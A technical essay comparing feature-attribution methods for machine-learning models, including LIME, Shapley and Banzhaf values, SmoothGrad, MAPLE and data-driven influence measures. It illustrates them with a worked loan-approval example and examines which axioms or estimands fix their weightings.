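The proof is simple in statistical terms. Under these weights, the presence of each feature is independent of the presence of the others, so the regression inputs are uncorrelated. Each coefficient is therefore the same as if its feature were the only input. For feature i, that is the weighted average output with the feature present minus the weighted average output with it absent. Because the features are independent, the others occur in the same proportions in both groups, so this difference is the average effect of adding feature i, which is the formula above.

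The dummy axiom holds because a feature that never changes the output has an average effect of zero. Linearity and symmetry also hold. In the loan model, income changes the output only when employment is present, which happens with probability p. The scores are therefore p for income, p for employment and 0 for the postcode.

The income score of 0.9 has a meaning that LIME's 0.892 lacks. It is the probability that income decides the outcome if each of the other features is independently available with probability 0.9. The scores add up to 1.8, so they violate efficiency, but their definition doesn't require them to add up to 1.

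LIME would need only a small change, from cosine distance to straight-line distance between the strings of ones and zeros. Its default kernel squares the cosine distance, which is roughly proportional to the number of missing features when only a few are missing. The weight therefore falls slowly at first and then faster, instead of by a constant factor for each missing feature. The square of the straight-line distance D is the number of missing features, so LIME's formula exp(−D²/σ²) would give weighted Banzhaf values with p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)).

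The original LIME paper came close to this with its straight-line distance between images. If removing a superpixel always turns it grey, the squared distance is a sum with one term for each removed superpixel, and the kernel is again a product. Image LIME chooses which superpixels to keep by coin flips, so weighting its samples with this kernel amounts to keeping each superpixel independently with its own probability pᵢ. Marichal and Mathonet allow unequal probabilities, and the dummy axiom still holds. It no longer holds in the LIME software, which switched to cosine distance.

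Unequal probabilities do break symmetry. If a model needs two patches to recognise a lion and either is useless alone, each patch's score equals the other's probability. The patch that differs less from grey then gets the higher score for no good reason. Counting missing features avoids this.

By the product rule, a user can also drop the kernel and put the whole weighting into the sampler. Keeping each superpixel with probability 0.9 and weighting every sample equally has the same limit as coin flips with the corresponding kernel. It is also much more practical, because a typical sample then keeps about 90 of 100 superpixels, whereas coin flips almost never keep that many.

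The same result explains why image LIME's violation of the dummy axiom is probably mild when there are many superpixels. Over the range of samples LIME draws, the kernel weight falls by a nearly constant 3 per cent for each superpixel removed, which corresponds to p of about 0.51. The drop is far from constant in the three-feature loan model, where removing one feature lowers the weight by 42 per cent and removing a second lowers the remaining weight by 90 per cent.

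Marichal and Mathonet show that the Shapley value is the average of the weighted Banzhaf values over all p from 0 to 1. In the loan model, income's weighted Banzhaf value is p, which averages to its Shapley value of 1/2. If approval requires all three features, each feature's weighted Banzhaf value is p², which averages to its Shapley value of 1/3. The plain Banzhaf value is a similar average, except that each feature has its own unknown probability instead of sharing one. When all three features are required, it is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4.

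Averaging over p might be reasonable if we have no idea how much of the input should be present. But if we want to know how the model behaves near this input, we have no reason to give p = 0.1 the same importance as p = 0.9. The regression does not determine which p we should use instead.

### Which weightings give an irrelevant feature zero

Independent inclusion is sufficient for the dummy axiom but not necessary, since the Shapley kernel satisfies the axiom without it. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. The paper mainly covers scores for groups of interacting features, with single-feature scores as the simplest case.

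They consider regressions without a penalty in which every subset has positive weight, and only the empty and full sets may have infinite weight. Linearity then always holds. Symmetry holds if and only if the weights depend only on subset size, and efficiency holds if and only if the empty and full sets both have infinite weight. If all the weights are finite, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom hold together if and only if the weight of a subset of size s is proportional to

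Σ from i = s to d of (−1)^(i − s) · C(d − s, i − s) · g(i)

where g(0) = 1 and, for i ≥ 1,

g(i) = the product over j = 0, …, i − 1 of [ a(a − b) + j(b − a²) ] / [ a − b + j(b − a²) ]

for two positive numbers a and b, with a > b, that make every weight positive.

If the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, they can be treated as probabilities. Then a is the probability that a given feature is present, b is the probability that two given features are both present, and g(i) is the probability that i given features are all present. The sum converts these into the probability that the features in a particular subset are present and all others are absent. If b = a², the features are independent, g(i) is aⁱ, and the scores are weighted Banzhaf values with p = a.

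For single-feature scores there is an equivalent condition that is much easier to check. Suppose that s of the other d − 1 features are present. The probability that feature i is present as well is

h(s) = w(s + 1) / [ w(s) + w(s + 1) ]

The dummy axiom holds if and only if h(s) is a straight-line function of s. A regression coefficient measures the association that remains after a linear adjustment for the other features. If h is a straight line, that adjustment removes every systematic link between feature i and the rest, so feature i gets a score of zero for any model that ignores it. If h is curved, some of the link remains, and feature i gets a nonzero score for at least one model that ignores it.

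Independent inclusion makes h constant. For the Shapley kernel, h(s) = s/(d − 1), which rises linearly from 0 to 1 and reaches those two values only because the weights at both ends are infinite. LIME's kernel in the loan example gives 1.000, 0.910 and 0.632 for s = 0, 1 and 2. The postcode's −0.019 comes from the difference between the first drop, 0.09, and the second, 0.28.

The original LIME sampler also passes the test. If the number of kept features is uniform from 0 to d and every sample has equal weight, then h(s) = (s + 1)/(d + 1), which is a straight line, and irrelevant features score zero. LIME's nonzero scores for irrelevant features therefore come from the proximity kernel.

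So three of the four Shapley axioms leave two numbers free, and a fourth axiom is needed to fix them. Tsai and colleagues show that adding efficiency gives the Shapley kernel. For three or more features, they show that adding 2-efficiency instead gives equal weights and the Banzhaf value. Under 2-efficiency, if two features are merged into one, the merged feature's score must equal the sum of their separate scores.

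### Seven weightings for one loan

The table shows the main candidates applied to the loan model. All use an additive surrogate with no penalty, so their results differ only because of their weights.

| Weighting | Weight of a sample with 3, 2, 1, 0 features kept | Income | Employment | Postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, σ = 0.25 | 1, 0.583, 0.057, about 0 | 0.892 | 0.892 | −0.019 | 1.764 |
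| LIME with efficiency enforced | infinite, 0.583, 0.057, infinite | 0.637 | 0.637 | −0.274 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Add one to nothing | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.9 | 1, 0.111, 0.012, 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Banzhaf | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | infinite, 0.333, 0.333, infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Only the two LIME rows give the postcode a nonzero score. The methods in the other five rows all satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, yet their scores for income range from 0 to 1. These axioms rule out the mistake of giving the postcode a nonzero score, but they do almost nothing to determine how important income was.

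LIME's scores here are very close to the weighted Banzhaf values for p = 0.9. Someone who likes these scores could switch to the Banzhaf weights, get nearly the same results, and gain a guarantee that irrelevant features score zero for every model. I think this is the strongest result in LIME's favour so far, because it keeps the preference for nearby samples and gives a reason for the kernel's shape.

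Banzhaf and Shapley values agree on this loan, but they differ if the lender splits a column. Suppose it replaces income with salary and bonus, and approval now requires salary, bonus and employment. Each of the three has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the two income columns together score 2/3, where income alone scored 1/2. The lender has raised income's apparent importance without changing any decision. The Banzhaf values of salary and bonus are 1/4 each, which still add up to 1/2, as 2-efficiency guarantees, but the three scores now add up to only 3/4 of the prediction. Weighted Banzhaf values with p = 0.9 satisfy neither efficiency nor 2-efficiency, and income's combined score rises from 0.9 to 1.62. *Explaining by Removing* concludes that the choice between efficiency and 2-efficiency may depend on the use. A refused applicant who wants a full account of the decision has reason to prefer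 efficiency, while an auditor who suspects the lender of rearranging its columns has reason to prefer 2-efficiency.

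## The case for stating what is being estimated instead of listing axioms

The applicant who prefers efficiency and the auditor who prefers 2-efficiency are asking different questions about the same model. It may be simpler to start from the question than from a list of axioms. Statisticians do this by naming the quantity they want to know, called an estimand, and judging a method by how well it estimates that quantity. In an opinion poll, for example, the estimand is the share of voters who support a candidate, and a good poll gets close to it.

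*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) recommends the same approach for explanations. An explanation algorithm summarizes a function in a few numbers, much as an average summarizes a dataset in one. But papers often introduce new algorithms without discussing what the numbers mean, and the position paper argues that researchers should design each algorithm to answer a specific question.

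In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) conclude that researchers proposed LIME and similar methods before defining the problem they were trying to solve. These methods all imitate the model near the input, but their designers don't agree on what "near" means. LIME draws samples around the input itself, while a method called GSLS draws them around the nearest point that the model classifies differently. When Poyiadzi and colleagues applied several such methods to one prediction of a small neural network, the samples covered very different regions. On census data, LIME and KernelSHAP gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and a user would have had no way to choose between them.

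### Explanations as approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, propose a definition that covers many methods at once. They call it local function approximation:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z

Here x₀ is the input, ξ is a random perturbation, and the neighbourhood Z is the distribution of perturbations. The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between the model f and the surrogate g, and its average must be zero exactly when f and g agree on every perturbation in the neighbourhood. Z combines each sample's frequency and weight, so sample relevance is part of the target's definition.

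Eight methods fit this definition with a linear surrogate. Some use the model's gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each feature.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the surrogate has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | the input plus Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | the input plus Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | the same, as the noise shrinks to zero | gradients |
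| Integrated Gradients | the input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × Input | the input multiplied by a number close to 1 | gradients |
| LIME | feature subsets, in proportion to an exponential kernel | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | feature subsets, in proportion to the Shapley kernel | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature singled out at a time | outputs |

For LIME and KernelSHAP, the equivalence holds mostly by definition, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. The result is still useful because it explains why two methods can disagree about a prediction without either being wrong. They approximate the model over different neighbourhoods or match different properties of it.

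Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in G can achieve over all inputs. For any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d(f, G). This is because every surrogate has an error of at least d(f, G) at some input, and one can build a neighbourhood around that input.

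In the loan model, every additive surrogate differs from the model's output by at least 0.25 on some application. The leave-one-out surrogate, for example, is exact near the input but off by 1 when income and employment are both missing. The theorem rules out a surrogate that is good everywhere, unless the model is simple enough to belong to G. It doesn't show that two sensible neighbourhoods must conflict, because the second neighbourhood might contain only a strange input that nobody cares about.

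### Is model recovery an axiom?

Han and colleagues add a rule for choosing among methods, which they call model recovery. If the black-box model belongs to the surrogate class, the method must be able to return that model exactly. If a method can't recover a linear model with a linear surrogate, it is hard to trust on a neural network.

The rule favours some methods over others for continuous features. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every €1,000 of income. For an applicant who earns €40,000, SmoothGrad returns the model's coefficient, 0.01. LIME returns 0.4 if it replaces a missing income with zero, because the coefficient is then multiplied by income in thousands. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when they explained 100 predictions of a linear regression for life expectancy. They count LIME and KernelSHAP as failing the rule, although a small change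 to the loss function would fix this in the linear case.

But 0.4 is exactly what the applicant's income adds compared with having no income, and efficiency requires that number. The value 0.01 is the right answer for someone who wants to know what an extra €1,000 would do. Requiring model recovery therefore means choosing the second question over the first.

The rule is also an axiom in the sense used so far. When every feature is either kept or removed, it is nearly the same as the inessential-games condition of Ruiz and colleagues. KernelSHAP satisfies that condition, and so does LIME without a penalty, whatever the kernel width. The rule therefore can't determine the weights, and Han and colleagues say that the choice among suitable methods depends on which neighbourhood suits the context.

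Model recovery differs from the Shapley axioms in one respect, which is that it follows from the aim of approximating the model. If the loss is zero only for a perfect match and the perturbations cover all inputs, minimizing the loss will select a perfect match whenever one is available. Anyone who wants an approximation therefore has to accept model recovery, but someone who wants to divide the credit for a prediction does not. The framework does not show that approximation is the better aim.

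### A target with a declared distribution

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had already built the user's choice of perturbations into a measure of explanation quality. The infidelity of a list of scores Φ is

INFD(Φ) = E[ ( I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

I is a random perturbation from a distribution that the user declares. I·Φ is the change in output that the scores predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the change that occurs. If the perturbations are varied enough, exactly one list of scores minimises this error:

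Φ* = ( E[ I Iᵀ ] )⁻¹ · E[ I · (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]

This is a least-squares regression of output changes on perturbations, with no intercept. As with LIME's kernels, some perturbation distributions give familiar scores, including leave-one-out and Shapley values (once the scores are multiplied by the feature values). Tiny changes to one feature at a time give the gradient. Yeh and colleagues also designed new distributions. For images, they remove square patches instead of scattered pixels, because a single missing pixel can mostly be inferred from its neighbors.

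A test of explanations needs a distribution too, and the choice of distribution can determine which method scores best. Han and colleagues changed the features each method ranked as unimportant and measured how much the output moved. LIME and KernelSHAP did best when the test replaced those features with zeros, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when it added noise to them.

Stating the target doesn't make the dummy axiom redundant, as the loan model shows. If each feature is removed with probability 1/2, the scores with the lowest infidelity are 0.625 for income, 0.625 for employment and 0.125 for the postcode, even though the model ignores the postcode. The output falls in three quarters of the samples, and because the regression has no intercept, the postcode's score absorbs part of that average fall. These scores are the exact solution to a clearly stated problem, and the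 same procedure would recover any linear model perfectly. Yeh and colleagues themselves warn that infidelity may not capture everything that makes an explanation good.

### What LIME estimates on tabular data

LIME's inventors did not state an estimand beyond the minimisation itself. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what the method converges to when the default software is used on numerical columns.

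The software splits each column into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each column and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin. For each column, the surrogate receives only an indicator, which is one if the value falls in the same bin as the input's and zero otherwise. Each column whose value falls in a different bin multiplies the sample's weight by the same factor, e^(−1/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width.

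Garreau and von Luxburg prove that with many samples and no penalty, the coefficients settle on an explicit formula. (The default penalty made almost no difference in their experiments with 5,000 samples.) Their formula rearranges to

score of feature j = weighted average output when j is in the input's bin − weighted average output when j is in another bin

They also prove that a column the model never uses gets a score of zero, because these weights make the scores weighted Banzhaf values.

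Writing down what LIME estimates shows that little of it is local. With ten columns and the default width that Garreau and von Luxburg give, each column falls in the same bin as the input in only about 26 per cent of the samples, after weighting. An applicant's score for income therefore describes the effect of being in that income bracket among imaginary applicants who differ from the real one in most other columns.

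For a linear model, the score is the model's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the average value in the input's bin and the average across the other bins. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from €0 to €100,000 and the model again adds 0.01 for every €1,000. With four bins, an applicant on €55,000 is in the bin from €50,000 to €75,000, which averages €62,500. The other three bins average about €45,800, so income scores 0.167. For an applicant on €45,000, it scores −0.167. With five bins, both applicants are in the middle bin, which averages €50,000, and the other four bins also average €50,000. Income therefore scores zero for both applicants, and would even if the model gave it a hundred times as much weight.

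Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrate this on a linear model with ten features, where going from four bins to five moves every score close to zero. They rightly object that changing the bins should not erase a feature that matters. But the zero is still correct, and means that the applicant's bracket is no better than the others on average. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, so income also gets a zero for an applicant who earns exactly €50,000. Reading a zero as "the model ignores income" is a mistake with both methods. The stronger objection to LIME is that its answer depends on the number of bins, which has nothing to do with what the applicant wanted to know.

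The bins cause another problem when a model's output is high in one small region and flat elsewhere. An input far from that region can still share a bin with it in one column. LIME then gives that column a positive score, although the output doesn't change anywhere near the input. Garreau and von Luxburg show this for a regression tree with two features, and they note that it happens less often as the number of columns grows.

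### Without bins, an average slope

Dropping the bins gives a target that is easier to interpret. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME without bins recovers the coefficients of a linear model as the number of samples grows. In the income example, every applicant would get a score of 0.01 per €1,000, whatever their income.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, go beyond linear models. Their C-LIME draws samples from a bell curve centred on the input and fits an ordinary linear regression, with no bins, no proximity kernel and no penalty. The distribution itself makes nearby samples more common. SmoothGrad draws the same samples but averages the model's gradients at them. Both converge to

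Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a))

where a is a random sample and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If the noise is independent with variance σ² in every column, the score of feature i is cov(aᵢ, f(a))/σ². This is the average slope of the model in the direction of feature i over the neighbourhood.

SmoothGrad was designed to remove noise from gradient maps and C-LIME comes from fitting surrogates, yet they converge to the same limit. This is good evidence for judging methods by what they estimate rather than by how they were motivated. It also means that users can choose between the two on practical grounds. C-LIME doesn't need access to the model's gradients, while SmoothGrad needed fewer samples in the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, who also prove that both explanations change gradually as the input moves, provided that the model's gradients are bounded.

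The equivalence requires a model without jumps. If a lender approves everyone above an income threshold and refuses everyone below it, the slope is zero on both sides, so SmoothGrad gives income a score of zero, but C-LIME gives it a positive score because approvals are more common among the samples with higher incomes. For decision trees, whose output changes only in jumps, the two methods estimate different quantities.

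### Error bars around the wrong number

When the target is defined, we can ask how far an estimate is likely to be from it. *φ-Table* (2025) treats feature scores as estimates that can vary with the perturbations drawn, the background data and the fitted model. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives confidence intervals for a summary of how large a feature's SHAP scores are across a population. For individual LIME explanations, the theorems of Garreau and von Luxburg and of Agarwal and colleagues give a number of samples that guarantees a chosen accuracy.

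The uncertainty in a LIME explanation can come from both the model and LIME's random sampling. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) splits the variance of an explanation into these two parts for a model with uncertain parameters. But the paper runs LIME once for each sampled version of the model, which measures only the total variance. Separating the two parts would take several runs per version. The distinction matters because drawing more perturbed samples reduces only the part due to LIME's sampling.

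More samples also can't help if a method estimates the wrong quantity for the purpose. Koriche and colleagues measured relevance error, the expected gap between the model's output on the explained input and its output on inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. On four benchmarks, their own methods, which force the surrogate to match the original prediction, had a lower error with 100 samples than LIME with 100,000. The comparison favours methods designed with this measure in mind. Still, a user who saw LIME's scores stabilise as the samples increased could easily mistake that stability for accuracy.

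### Whether the target is worth knowing

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. Disclosure would help an auditor, who could see that a lender had used five income brackets and repeat the analysis with four. But a lender can disclose its target honestly and still have chosen it because the results look harmless.

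An explicit target can also be useless. Yeh and colleagues define a second measure, sensitivity, as the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. An explanation that gives the same list of scores for every input minimises sensitivity.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, give a less contrived example. They write that the exact quantities behind LIME and Shapley values "remain unclear", which is too strong given the formula for tabular LIME, but their main objection doesn't depend on this claim. Suppose a lender's model uses income and employment for applicants under 65, and pension and savings for those 65 and over. The model doesn't use a 30-year-old's pension. But if the features are independent, the pension's Shapley value is half the share of older applicants, multiplied by how much more this pension would add than an average one under the older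 applicants' formula. The half arises because the pension can matter only if it is added before age, which happens in half of the random orders.

This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the model does use pensions for some people. The number also has an exact meaning, but it is a poor answer for a 30-year-old who asks what decided the application. Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME has the same problem with such models, even when it is computed exactly.

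Other targets mislead because people read too much into them. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* notes that LIME can give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome but help the model correct another feature. For example, a model might use a regional price index to adjust stated incomes. The index could get a large score even if it were unrelated to repayment. The score would describe the model correctly, but an analyst who took it as a fact about borrowers would be wrong.

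*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal test of whether a target is worth knowing. Suppose an auditor knows only that a lender's model is some decision tree. One prediction rules out the trees that would have predicted something else, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it leaves a less complex class of models than before. They measure complexity by how well a class of functions can fit random noise.

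By this standard, SHAP explanations are not informative about decision trees in general, and gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, because the model could still do almost anything at other inputs. SHAP becomes informative if the auditor knows that the tree is shallow, and gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small. An explanation can also become informative if the developer guarantees that the same explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

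These results are serious for both axiomatic and estimand-based methods, since SHAP and the gradient both have precisely defined targets. They don't settle the matter for LIME, because Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate gradient and prove their theorem for the exact gradient at a point, whereas LIME's scores summarise a whole neighbourhood. Their standard is also demanding. An applicant who learns that income lowered the score by 0.3 has learned something about one decision, even if the models that remain possible are as complex as before. But the objection applies fully when an applicant wants to know what to change, because that depends on how the model treats a different application.

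Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation's worth by how much it improves a specified decision. They separate the best performance any agent could achieve with the explanation, the part of that value people don't already achieve without it, and how much people actually improve when they receive it. Suppose a loan officer is deciding which refusals to review. If even an ideal reader of LIME's scores would catch no more mistaken refusals than were caught without them, estimating the scores more precisely would not help with that job. The same scores might still help an applicant decide whether to reapply, so their value for that decision would have to be measured separately.

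## The case for defining relevance on data points rather than feature subsets

A refused applicant might learn more from other people's applications than from copies of their own with their income deleted. If similar people with slightly higher incomes were approved, income probably mattered. An explanation based on other applications still needs a rule for how much each data point counts, and axioms about data might provide one.

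### Six axioms for labelled data

Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, start from a dataset in which every point has one of two labels, such as approved or refused. They ask how each feature influenced the label of one point x, and they never query the model. A positive score for a feature means that, for points similar to x, increasing the feature makes x's own label more likely. They require six axioms:

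- Shift invariance: adding the same amounts to every data point leaves the scores unchanged.
- Rotation and reflection faithfulness: rotating or reflecting the whole dataset rotates or reflects the list of scores in the same way.
- Continuity: the scores change continuously as the data points move.
- Flip invariance: swapping the two labels throughout leaves the scores unchanged.
- Monotonicity: a new point with a higher value of a feature cannot lower that feature's score if it has the same label as x, and cannot raise it if it has the other label.
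- Non-bias: if coin flips decide every label except x's own, each feature's expected score is zero.

The case depends mostly on monotonicity. For example, if a bank blames a refusal on the applicant's age, finding older applicants who were also refused should strengthen the claim, while finding some who were approved should weaken it.

Sliwinski and colleagues prove that a method satisfies all six axioms if and only if it has the form

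φ(x) = Σ over all other points y of α(‖y − x‖) · s(y) · (y − x)

where s(y) is 1 if y has the same label as x and −1 otherwise, and α is any non-negative function of the distance between them. They call this a monotone influence measure. Each point with the same label pulls the scores towards itself, and each point with the other label pushes them away. (Strictly, the continuity axiom also rules out an α with jumps.)

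The axioms place almost no other constraints on α, so they leave the distance weighting open, which can leave even the sign of a feature's score undetermined. Suppose an applicant with an income of €40,000 was refused, and the only other people in the data are one on €50,000 who was approved and one on €100,000 who was refused. With incomes in thousands, the score for income is 60·α(60) − 10·α(10). If α is constant at 1, the score is 50, so a higher income appears to favour refusal. If α is 1/distance, the score is 0. If α is 1/distance², the score is about −0.08, so a higher income appears to favour approval.

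Sliwinski and colleagues say it would be natural for α to fall with distance, but acknowledge that their axioms do not require this. To help choose α, they show that their measure also solves an optimisation problem. It points in the direction with the highest total cosine similarity to the points that share x's label, counting similarity to the other points negatively. But this total is weighted by another function of distance, which the user also has to choose. The axioms therefore fix the form of the formula but, like LIME, leave the user to decide how to weight points by distance.

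### Cosine similarity against squared error

Sliwinski and colleagues describe LIME as the same kind of method as their own measure, but with a different objective. LIME minimises the squared error of a linear surrogate, whereas their measure maximises cosine similarity. They also argue that LIME violates the first four axioms (shift invariance, rotation and reflection faithfulness, continuity and flip invariance) because it converts inputs to binary strings.

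LIME does violate the rotation and continuity axioms. A rotation mixes columns such as income and age, though it is hard to see why a loan explanation should hold after such mixing. Continuity fails because an applicant whose income crosses the edge of a LIME bin can get a very different score. It is less clear that LIME violates the other two axioms. Tabular LIME takes its bins from the quartiles of the data, so they shift with the data if every income rises by the same amount. Swapping the labels also makes no difference, provided LIME explains the probability of whichever class the model predicted. The monotone influence measure can itself change if a bank records income in thousands of euros instead of euros, because that changes which applicants are close together.

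This comparison leaves out an advantage of squared error, that a regression adjusts for the other features. We can treat the eight samples from the loan model as the dataset, with the intact application as x, and set α to 1/distance², as Sliwinski and colleagues do in their experiments. The squared distance is then the number of missing features. Income and employment each score 7/3, and the postcode scores 1/3 although the model ignores it.

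A model that approves everyone gives a worse result. All seven other samples have the same label as x and lie in the direction of removing features, so every feature scores −7/3. Only an α that is zero at all these distances can prevent this. LIME without a penalty scores every feature zero, because the intercept absorbs a constant output.

Working from data alone causes a similar problem in practice. Sliwinski and colleagues applied an adapted version of their measure to the Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List, which scores people's risk of involvement in a shooting. The algorithm behind the list used eight attributes, which did not include race. For one person, the three largest influences by this measure were age, the year of their latest contact with the police, and race, of which the algorithm used only age. The researchers attribute such results to correlations in the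 data and accept that only access to the model can establish that race is not an input.

The measure has one attractive link to game theory. If the data points are all the subsets of features, summing feature i's influence over every starting subset that lacks it gives a fixed multiple of its Banzhaf value. Sliwinski and colleagues prove this for α = 1/distance, where distance is the number of features that differ, but their counting argument works for any α. The distance weighting cancels out when we average over all starting subsets. It matters only when we explain a single prediction, and the axioms don't specify it in that case.

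### Letting a forest decide what is near

Instead of choosing a distance formula, we could learn from the prediction task which points belong together. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, do this with a method called MAPLE. To explain a black-box model, they train a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, to predict the model's outputs. Each tree sorts the training points into groups called leaves by asking questions such as whether income exceeds €30,000. The weight of a training point y in the explanation of x is

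w(y, x) = (1/K) · Σ over the K trees of [ 1/nₖ(x) if y is in the same leaf as x, and 0 otherwise ]

where nₖ(x) is the number of training points in x's leaf in tree k. If there are two trees, and a past applicant shares a leaf of five people with x in one of them but not in the other, that applicant's weight is ½ · ⅕, or 0.1. MAPLE then fits a linear model with these weights, using the features that best separate the outputs at the top of the trees.

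The forest's own prediction for x is the average of the training outputs under these same weights. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) describes forest regression as equivalent to a nearest-neighbour method with an adaptive local metric. If the postcode has no effect on the output, the trees will rarely split on it, and applicants from anywhere in the country can count as near. LIME's kernel, by contrast, treats removing the postcode as just as large a step as removing income.

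Sarpong and Commey write that this gives MAPLE "a clearer statistical object" than a generic proximity kernel. That seems fair, because a forest with badly chosen leaves will predict badly on new data, which makes it possible to test the weighting without judging any explanations. But weights that are good for predicting an output may not be good for explaining it.

The difference shows near a threshold. Plumb and colleagues trained a forest on 200 points with five features, where the output was a step function of one feature plus noise. The trees split at or near the step, so the most influential training points for an input were almost all on that input's side of the step. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below €30,000, and an applicant earns €29,000. MAPLE would mostly select other refused applicants as neighbours. Income makes no difference among them, so MAPLE could give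 it a local effect of zero even though it decided the refusal.

Plumb and colleagues recognise this problem and offer a diagnostic. If the influential points are not centred on the input for some feature, there is probably a jump nearby. In the lender's case, the influential points' incomes would stop abruptly at €30,000, so the applicant would have reason not to read the zero as meaning that income is irrelevant.

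Plumb and colleagues also compared MAPLE and LIME as explanations of a support vector regression, a nonlinear model, on eight datasets. They moved each input slightly at random and measured how well the explanation predicted the model's new output. When the random changes had a standard deviation of 0.1 (on features scaled to a standard deviation of 1), MAPLE had the lower error on seven datasets. On housing data, for example, its error was 0.206 against LIME's 0.366. At a standard deviation of 0.25, MAPLE was significantly better on four datasets and LIME on the three with the most features. They consider 0.25 unreasonably large for a local explanation with many features. The result at 0.1 is good evidence for MAPLE as a whole, but not for its weights in particular, because the two methods also differ in which points they use and how they select features.

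MAPLE also does not satisfy linearity. Its forest is trained on the model's outputs, so its weights depend on them. A forest trained on the average of two credit models will generally have different leaves from the forests trained on each.

### Every linear explanation is an integral

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) keep only one standard axiom, linearity. They argue that it becomes too restrictive when combined with completeness (efficiency relative to a baseline input x′) and sensitivity (their name for the dummy axiom).

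Their argument starts with a model that depends on only one feature. Sensitivity gives the other features zero, so completeness gives the whole change in output to that feature. By linearity, the scores of any linear model are then its coefficients multiplied by x − x′. A smooth model f is a linear function plus a remainder R, so

φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R)

where ∇f(x₀) is the gradient at any chosen point x₀, and ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. If x₀ is the input and the baseline is zero, the first term is Gradient × Input.

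For inputs scaled from 0 to 1, they prove that the norm of the vector of remainder scores is at most L·d·M/2. d is the number of features, and M is the model's greatest curvature, measured by the norm of its matrix of second derivatives. L bounds how much the scores can change per unit change in the model's outputs.

The bound is informative only if the model is nearly linear. For example, a smooth loan model might multiply income by employment, both scaled from 0 to 1. For an applicant with the maximum of each and a baseline of zero, Gradient × Input gives each feature 1, while each Shapley value is ½. The remainder scores are therefore as large as the Shapley values, yet well within the bound, which is 2 because M is 1 and L is 2. The bound would also hold if we took the gradient at the baseline, where the first term gives both features zero.

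Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks where the flat pieces of a network's output meet. But the curvature at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, and the bound grows with it. The theorem doesn't constrain LIME in any case, because LIME violates completeness.

In their alternative, they first assign scores to indicator functions, which return 1 inside a box of input space and 0 outside. They then approximate a continuous model by a sum of many small boxes and add up the scores. With two features scaled from 0 to 1, they propose that each feature should score zero if its value lies outside the box, and otherwise the width of the box along the other feature. As the boxes shrink, the first feature's score becomes the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies uniformly over its range.

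This starting rule gives strange answers, though they call it natural. If a lender approves everyone whose scaled income is above 0.1 and ignores the postcode, an approved applicant's income scores 1 and the postcode scores 0.9, which is the overall approval rate.

The construction doesn't depend on that rule, and a more general theorem underlies it. If a method is linear, and small changes to a continuous model's outputs make only small changes to its scores, then every score has the form

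φⱼ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμⱼ,ₓ(y)

where μⱼ,ₓ is a signed measure, which assigns a positive or negative amount to each region of input space. There is exactly one such measure for each feature j and input x. Choosing an explanation method of this kind therefore means choosing how much the output at every possible input adds to or subtracts from each score.

This is a better definition of relevance than a kernel weight, and it explains why some relevances must be negative. A model with a constant output of 1 gives feature j a score equal to the sum of μⱼ,ₓ. The dummy axiom requires that score to be zero, so the positive and negative relevances must cancel. A method that only adds outputs, like the averaging rule above, cannot satisfy the axiom.

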